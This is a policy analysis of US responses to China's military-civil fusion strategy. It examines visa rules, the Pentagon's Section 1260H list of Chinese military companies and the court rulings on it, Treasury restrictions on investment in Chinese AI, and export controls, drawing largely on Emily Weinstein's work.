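Kania and Laskai criticised the proclamation for defining the strategy as Chinese actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies" for military use. They thought this described technology transfer in general and missed the core of MCF. Many people who take technology illegally have no visible connection to MCF, so a rule based on MCF could miss them while turning away students who posed no risk. Kania and Laskai also warned that visa refusals would look arbitrary unless the government explained how it judged risk.

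Weinstein's estimate doesn't rebut this criticism, because a rule that affects 1 percent of students can still apply to the wrong 1 percent. The estimate doesn't measure how many of those students would have passed technology to the PLA. It does rebut the broader charge that the government was treating every Chinese student as a suspect. President Biden kept the proclamation in force after taking office.

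Weinstein and her critics agreed about TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. When the Trump administration tried to ban the app in 2020, the Commerce Department announced that the company was "an active participant in civil-military fusion" and had to cooperate with Chinese intelligence. The department later removed the announcement. In the ChinaFile exchange of May 2021, Weinstein called the announcement a misunderstanding of MCF, because the real grounds for the ban were data collection and privacy. Kania and Laskai had already written in Defense One that the administration could produce little evidence of harm to national security.

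The mistake matters because a government can have good reasons to worry about how an app handles personal data without showing that the app's owner helps the PLA. The Commerce Department made its concern about data look weaker by also claiming that the owner helps the PLA, which it could not easily prove.

Weinstein wanted officials to invoke military-civil fusion "only in the most discrete and targeted way". She gave two examples of its use in policy. The Commerce Department put the chipmaker SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020 for supporting China's military modernisation. In 2018 the Energy Department adopted a policy of normally refusing exports to China General Nuclear Power Group, citing the illegal diversion of American civil nuclear technology. The Energy Department's policy is the better model because it names a particular kind of misconduct. Weinstein did not set out the evidence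 against SMIC.

Her emphasis had changed since February, when she was defending existing policy against critics. The TikTok announcement was not new, so it cannot fully explain the change. In March, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had too little evidence for its listing of the phone maker Xiaomi. That ruling may have contributed, as Weinstein had cited it in her testimony. Her two positions are still consistent, because she thought both that the strategy was a serious challenge and that officials who cited it carelessly would make poor policy.

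### Why Weinstein opposed a single definition

Weinstein thought MCF too broad for a single government-wide definition, though one might seem an obvious remedy for careless use of the term. The visa proclamation's drafters, for example, reduced MCF to the acquisition of foreign technology, which is the part that visa rules can affect. That definition would be of little use to an official studying Chinese investment funds or defence procurement.

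The interagency working group Weinstein proposed instead would also follow Chinese domestic politics and write a quarterly report for government employees, with an unclassified summary for the public. The Department of Homeland Security had set up a China working group in July 2020, but it covered much more than MCF and technology transfer, and she did not know whether it would survive the change of administration.

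Such a group might have caught the TikTok error, since someone who knew the subject could have challenged the claim before the department published it. It would do less to stop two departments from applying different standards to the same company.

Cheung, another contributor to the ChinaFile exchange, was more worried about loose language and suggested that analysts might do better with the term "civil-military integration", which would let them compare China with the United States and other countries. Cheung expected the policy debate to become even more confused without agreed concepts. This suggestion is compatible with Weinstein's proposal, because researchers can measure integration the same way even if Congress and the departments write different legal tests.

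### Whether the United States can change Chinese behaviour

Weinstein advised the Biden administration not to design policies around crippling or changing China's strategy. In her testimony, she wrote that outside attempts to do either had so far failed. She preferred strengthening American technology, manufacturing and workforce training, working with allies, and limiting particular risks while allowing cooperation that served US interests.

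Kania and Laskai agreed that American criticism was unlikely to alter the fundamentals of MCF, but they thought Chinese companies might be open to influence. In their ChinaFile comment, they proposed to "drive a wedge" between the Chinese government and the technology firms it depends on. Companies that stayed out of military work, and disclosed enough about themselves to show it, would get better access to the American market. The proposal follows from their view that Chinese firms respond to profit and sometimes resist the state. A company with large overseas sales has more to lose from a reputation for military work than it is likely to gain from a few PLA contracts.

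Weinstein doubted that carrots and sticks would change either commercial behaviour or government strategy, and her argument about Party power is a serious objection to the proposal. A company may sincerely promise to avoid military work and still be unable to refuse if the security services ask for help. American officials would also struggle to check the promise. Kania and Laskai themselves distinguished between finding no evidence that a company works with the PLA and confirming that it does not. But the proposal could still be useful if it led only some capable firms to turn down PLA contracts, because the military would then have fewer suppliers to choose from.

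The contract study suggests that the offer would appeal least to some of the most important firms. For a small Chinese company, military work can bring government subsidies, higher margins than civilian sales, and access to later contracts that the PLA does not advertise. A firm with no American customers would gain very little by giving these up. The offer is better suited to large companies with global ambitions.

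The CSET researchers were wary of broad pressure. In CSET's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, McFaul said that the range of technologies in the contracts pointed to America's limited ability to constrain China's military modernisation. Sam Bresnick, a co-author of the study, saw momentum in Washington towards a "sledgehammer approach" because it was easy. The vast majority of the private vendors in the study were not under sanctions, so existing sanctions cannot settle whether a more selective policy would work.

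## Choosing which companies to put on export control and investment lists

On 12 March 2021, a week before Weinstein testified to the US-China commission, a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked the Pentagon from treating the phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company". The Pentagon had relied mainly on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award to its founder, Lei Jun. Weinstein quoted the judge's view that the designation "lacked substantial evidence", and cited the case as an example of how hard such decisions are when MCF blurs the line between civilian and defence companies. The Pentagon agreed to drop the listing that May.

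Most large Chinese technology companies invest in 5G or AI, so Xiaomi's investments did little to set it apart. Officials needed clearer criteria, and Congress had just written some in Section 1260H of the 2021 defence law.

### What makes a company a "Chinese military company"

Brunner and Weinstein (2021), in *Chinese Military-Civil Fusion and Section 1260H*, explained how the new law worked. The Pentagon could list a company that did commercial business, operated in the United States and met one of two tests. The ownership test covered companies that the PLA, or another body under the Central Military Commission, owned or controlled, and companies that acted on their behalf. The other test covered "military-civil fusion contributors" to China's defence industry. Congress set out eight categories of contributor, including companies that:

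- knowingly receive government help through science and technology programmes that military-industrial planners began;
- are affiliated with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, including through research projects;
- receive assistance or direction from the defence-industry regulator;
- are located in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, or affiliated with one;
- hold a military production licence.

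The last category let the defence secretary add any other company he thought appropriate. Brunner and Weinstein expected courts to limit it to companies similar to those in the other seven categories.

Redleaf, an invented company, makes cameras for factory robots. Its founders own all of it. Its workshop is in a military-civil fusion zone, where it rents because the rent is low, and it has a research project with one of the industry ministry's universities. It has a sales office in California and has never sold anything to the PLA. Redleaf does not meet the ownership test, but its location in the zone puts it in one of the contributor categories, and the research project arguably puts it in another. The Pentagon could try to list it without evidence of any military sale. Redleaf could argue that it is not a contributor because it contributes nothing to the defence industry, but the courts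 have not yet settled whether that argument is valid.

Brunner and Weinstein liked the contributor categories because they covered relationships that don't appear in ordinary defence contracts. But they warned that "affiliated with" was hard to interpret, as lawsuits over the older Pentagon list had already shown, and suggested that Congress define it. Congress did so in December 2024, defining the term as "in close formal or informal association", but officials and judges still have to decide what counts as close.

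### From a narrow law to a list of 188

In 2021 Brunner and Weinstein thought the new list might be narrower than the old one. The older law covered companies affiliated with any Chinese government ministry, while the ownership test in Section 1260H focused on the armed forces. In December 2024 Congress removed much of that difference by adding affiliation to the ownership test and extending the test to the police, the Ministry of State Security, the industry ministry and SASAC, the commission that supervises China's centrally owned state companies.

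The Pentagon's June 2026 list has 188 entities, according to DLA Piper's *DoD updates and expands list of Chinese military companies operating in US* (2026). They include the e-commerce company Alibaba, the search and AI company Baidu and the electric car maker BYD. The forecast was reasonable given the law in 2021, which Congress later rewrote.

The amendments also require the Pentagon to publish a reason for each listing. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the same reasons for Alibaba and Baidu. Each is "indirectly affiliated with SASAC", and each counts as a military-civil fusion contributor because it is affiliated with the industry ministry. BYD has similar ties to both bodies and also "resides in or is affiliated with" a fusion zone. The robot maker Unitree counts as a contributor because it is a "Little Giant",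 a title the Chinese government gives to promising specialised firms.

These reasons identify a relationship but give no evidence of it. A reader cannot tell whether Alibaba's affiliation with the industry ministry is a joint laboratory, a grant or something weaker. The entry for the aircraft maker AVIC is much easier to assess because SASAC directly owns and controls the company. The list therefore includes both arms makers and companies whose published connection to the military is a tie to a civilian ministry.

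A listing also has more serious consequences for a company than it did in 2021, when Brunner and Weinstein described the law as a tool for "naming and shaming". The Pentagon has been barred from contracting directly with listed companies since 30 June 2026, and the ban widens a year later, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Pentagon contractors must also avoid lobbyists who work for listed companies. In July a federal judge temporarily exempted Alibaba from the lobbying restriction while considering the company's lawsuit (Fortune, 2026).

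### What the courts have made of the criteria

The Pentagon gave a one-sentence reason for listing the drug research company WuXi AppTec, stating that SASAC indirectly owned it and that it was indirectly affiliated with the defence-industry regulator and the PLA. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that the evidence for all three claims was probably inadequate and blocked the listing while the case continues (*WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense*, 2026).

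The ownership claim came from a misread percentage. Pentagon officials believed that an AVIC investment fund owned 5.32 percent of WuXi, but that figure was the share of the fund's portfolio held in WuXi stock in 2019. WuXi calculated that the fund had held about $200,000 of its stock, or 0.001 percent of the company.

The Pentagon based its claims of affiliation on a Chinese government record of approvals for drug studies. It treated WuXi as the partner of universities and a PLA hospital, but the record listed WuXi or its subsidiaries only as outside laboratories. The University of Michigan had a more prominent role than WuXi in one of the studies, and the judge observed that the Pentagon's reasoning would make the university a Chinese military company too.

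The judge also doubted that the law allows a listing for "indirect" affiliation, since the words "directly or indirectly" seem to apply only to ownership and control. The court did not need to decide the point. If other judges agree, Alibaba and Baidu would have a good argument against the first of the two reasons given for listing each of them, and the Pentagon would have to rely on their ties to the industry ministry.

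WuXi had explained its business to Pentagon officials in 2024 and 2025, but it first saw the internal report containing these mistakes during the lawsuit. Eleven days after the WuXi ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington decided a challenge by the laser-sensor maker Hesai. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, held that the Pentagon must normally show a company the unclassified evidence and let it reply before listing it. The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrects the procedure, and did not consider whether Hesai met the criteria for listing.

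The drone maker DJI had lost a similar argument four days earlier. It claimed that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because DJI led the market. Hesai instead pointed to its automatic exclusion from government contracts, and the court accepted this as enough.

DJI's case is more informative about the criteria. In *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, Judge Garcia (2026) upheld the finding that DJI knowingly received help through a programme of China's military-industrial planners. The evidence was a news article reporting that a Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks. The court thought it reasonable to infer that DJI had received them.

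DJI objected that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell had the same status but were not on the list. The court replied that the Pentagon did not have to investigate every comparable company before listing one. That makes the law workable, but it also means officials may have many more eligible companies than they list, and need not explain why they chose one over another.

The Pentagon had also concluded that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, but blacked out its whole explanation. The appeals court sent the question of DJI's contribution back to the lower court, which may examine the classified evidence. The appeals court assumed, without deciding, that the Pentagon had to prove a contribution, because both sides agreed that it did. A lower-court judge in Hesai's case had ruled in 2025 that the law requires this proof. If higher courts agree, a company like Redleaf could not be listed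 for its address alone.

Together the rulings leave the Pentagon wide discretion over which ties matter, provided that it describes them accurately and hears the company first.

### Restricting investment by end user

The 1260H List does not stop Americans from investing in the companies on it. The Treasury's CMIC List does, but only for publicly traded securities, and much US money reached Chinese AI companies by other routes. Weinstein studied these investments using Crunchbase, a database of company funding. Between 2015 and 2021, 167 US investors took part in 401 investments in Chinese AI companies, 17 percent of the 2,299 recorded worldwide. The 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, though the data do not separate the American share from that of other investors. About 91 percent of the deals came at the venture capital stage, which a ban on buying listed shares does not cover and where investors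 often provide advice and useful contacts as well as money.

In August 2023 President Biden ordered the Treasury to restrict US investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. For AI, the Treasury considered covering systems used "exclusively" or "primarily" for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance purposes. In a response for CSET, Weinstein and her co-author argued that officials would find it nearly impossible to identify an "exclusively" military AI system. The language-learning app Duolingo, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to simulate conversations, while the defence software company Palantir was integrating similar models into a battlefield platform.

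They proposed banning investment in named end users instead, based on an expanded CMIC List. The Treasury, which had not updated the list since 2021, would add companies from the Entity List and the 1260H List that had been listed for supporting China's military modernisation or surveillance. The ban would cover private share purchases, loans and joint ventures as well as public securities. It would also apply to any company at least 50 percent owned by a listed company, so a 45 percent stake like the one an AVIC subsidiary once held in a Shenzhen research company would not be enough.

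This would spare investors from judging whether an AI system was military. It would also avoid technical thresholds, which might cover civilian products or become outdated as AI changed. But Chinese companies can change their names or hide their affiliations, and Weinstein and her co-author admitted that the government could end up playing "whack-a-mole". They therefore wanted investors to notify the Treasury of a wider range of AI deals, so that it could block or undo a dangerous deal with an unlisted company. They advised the Treasury to do this rarely, because investors who feared losing their deals would stop reporting them.

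Drawing on the other lists also risks copying their errors. If the Treasury had copied the Pentagon's entry for WuXi, for example, it would have banned investment in the company because of a misread fund report. Under the proposal, officials would select names rather than import whole lists, which reduces this risk, but they could still choose wrongly if the evidence they check is poor.

A follow-up post from CSET applied the Treasury's planned rules to real investments, including one that the American chip company Qualcomm made in 2016 in 7Invensun, a Chinese eye-tracking firm. The researchers knew of no PLA contract that 7Invensun had won, but the company had published research with the PLA's Air Force Aviation University on tracking pilots' eye movements during training. An investor who looked only for contracts would have missed this connection. The researchers thought the new rules would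 probably prohibit a similar investment. The joint research is much stronger evidence than the Pentagon had against WuXi, because it connects 7Invensun's own technology to a military task.

The Treasury's final rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, combines the two approaches. It prohibits US investment in Chinese developers of AI designed exclusively, or intended, for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. It also prohibits investment in developers of systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological, which is the kind of technical threshold Weinstein and her co-author had warned against. Investors must report deals involving some less powerful systems. Deals that would otherwise only need reporting are prohibited if the Chinese company is on the Entity List or the CMIC List.

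The COINS Act, part of the 2026 defence law, requires the president to report every two years on whether any company on the 1260H List qualifies for the CMIC List, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). This resembles the review Weinstein wanted in the 2023 proposal, although a report does not oblige the Treasury to list any company.

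### Export controls by company and by use

The Commerce Department cited military-civil fusion when it put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List. In her ChinaFile comment, Weinstein used SMIC, which is partly state-owned, as an example of how tracing links between defence bodies and apparently private firms can help officials make decisions. The department would normally refuse licences for items needed only to make the most advanced chips, at 10 nanometres or below, and would consider other applications case by case. SMIC could therefore still hope to buy equipment for making older kinds of chip, which the PLA also uses.

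A listing like SMIC's works only for companies the government has already identified. In a 2023 article for CSET, Weinstein and Kevin Wolf, a former senior Commerce Department official, drew attention to "catch-all" controls, which depend on how the buyer will use a product. Since the early 1990s, exporters have needed a licence to send even ordinary American goods abroad if they know the goods will help to make or use missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. For example, an American lens maker could sell to Redleaf without a licence unless it knew the lenses would go into a missile.

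Legally, "knowing" something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and an exporter cannot escape responsibility by deliberately avoiding the facts. Exporters must resolve any warning signs before they ship. If the Commerce Department suspects a dangerous use that the exporter has not noticed, it can tell the exporter to apply for a licence.

Separate rules restrict what Americans may do to support such weapons, even when the technology is foreign or freely available. Weinstein and Wolf thought these rules useful for AI, because the government cannot realistically stop the export of a model that anyone can download, but it can forbid an American to help someone build a biological weapon with it. In December 2022 Congress allowed the department to extend the rules to Americans who support foreign military, security and intelligence services.

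Weinstein and Wolf acknowledged that the controls do not cover foreign companies trading in goods outside American jurisdiction, or exporters who do not know of a dangerous use and have not been told of one by the department. The second gap matters especially for MCF because a civilian buyer may pass a product on without telling the seller. The older catch-all rules also apply only to particular weapons, so they would not cover software for PLA logistics, for example.

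China is also subject to a control on exports for military use. A company's appearance on a Pentagon list can be a warning sign under that control, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026). The Commerce Department took that position on the predecessor of the 1260H List. A 1260H listing can therefore affect exports without banning them, by giving the seller a reason to ask more questions.

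In September 2025 the department tried to close another gap with its "affiliates rule". Until then, a separate subsidiary of a company on the Entity List usually escaped the parent's restrictions unless officials had listed it too. The new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms, and treated a significant minority stake as a warning sign. That makes it harder to evade a listing by setting up a subsidiary, though a listed owner could still sell its stake down to 49 percent. Exporters also have to trace Chinese ownership, which is difficult.

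The department suspended the rule on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, so the rule applies again unless the department has extended the pause.

### Better information for officials and companies

Weinstein mainly proposed ways to improve the government's information. In her testimony, she urged the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to hire people who could read Chinese and understood China's institutions. The SEC could then check the accounts of US-listed Chinese companies without depending on Beijing for the material, and could help the Pentagon assess military connections. Such staff might have recognised what a third-party laboratory does in a Chinese drug study. But the mistake about WuXi's ownership was financial, so the government also needs people who understand investment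 funds.

She also proposed a public collection of due-diligence material for universities and companies that lack the time or language skills to investigate a Chinese partner. She did not expect it to deter everyone. Synopsys, for example, would not have needed a database to know that the university where it apparently gave a training session on advanced chip design belonged to the PLA. Weinstein concluded that some American institutions overlook such connections for money or market access, and that more information would not change their minds, though it would make it harder for them to claim ignorance afterwards.

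Weinstein endorsed a proposal for a government supply chain office that would audit suppliers and set reporting rules for industry. She wanted the office to have its own China specialists, who would investigate compliance and try to anticipate where Beijing might gain control of an essential component.

Restrictions can also make this research harder. Weinstein called the investment ban and a law that could force Chinese companies off US stock exchanges "promising first steps", but warned that companies that leave US exchanges also stop filing reports there. Researchers would then have to rely on filings in mainland China, which she described as difficult to obtain, or in Hong Kong, where she feared access might shrink. Mainland filings can still be useful, since her evidence on Tongfang's military sales came from the reports of a company listed in Shanghai. Still, she wanted the government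 to weigh the protection that delisting gives American investors against the loss of records that could help it identify the next company to restrict.
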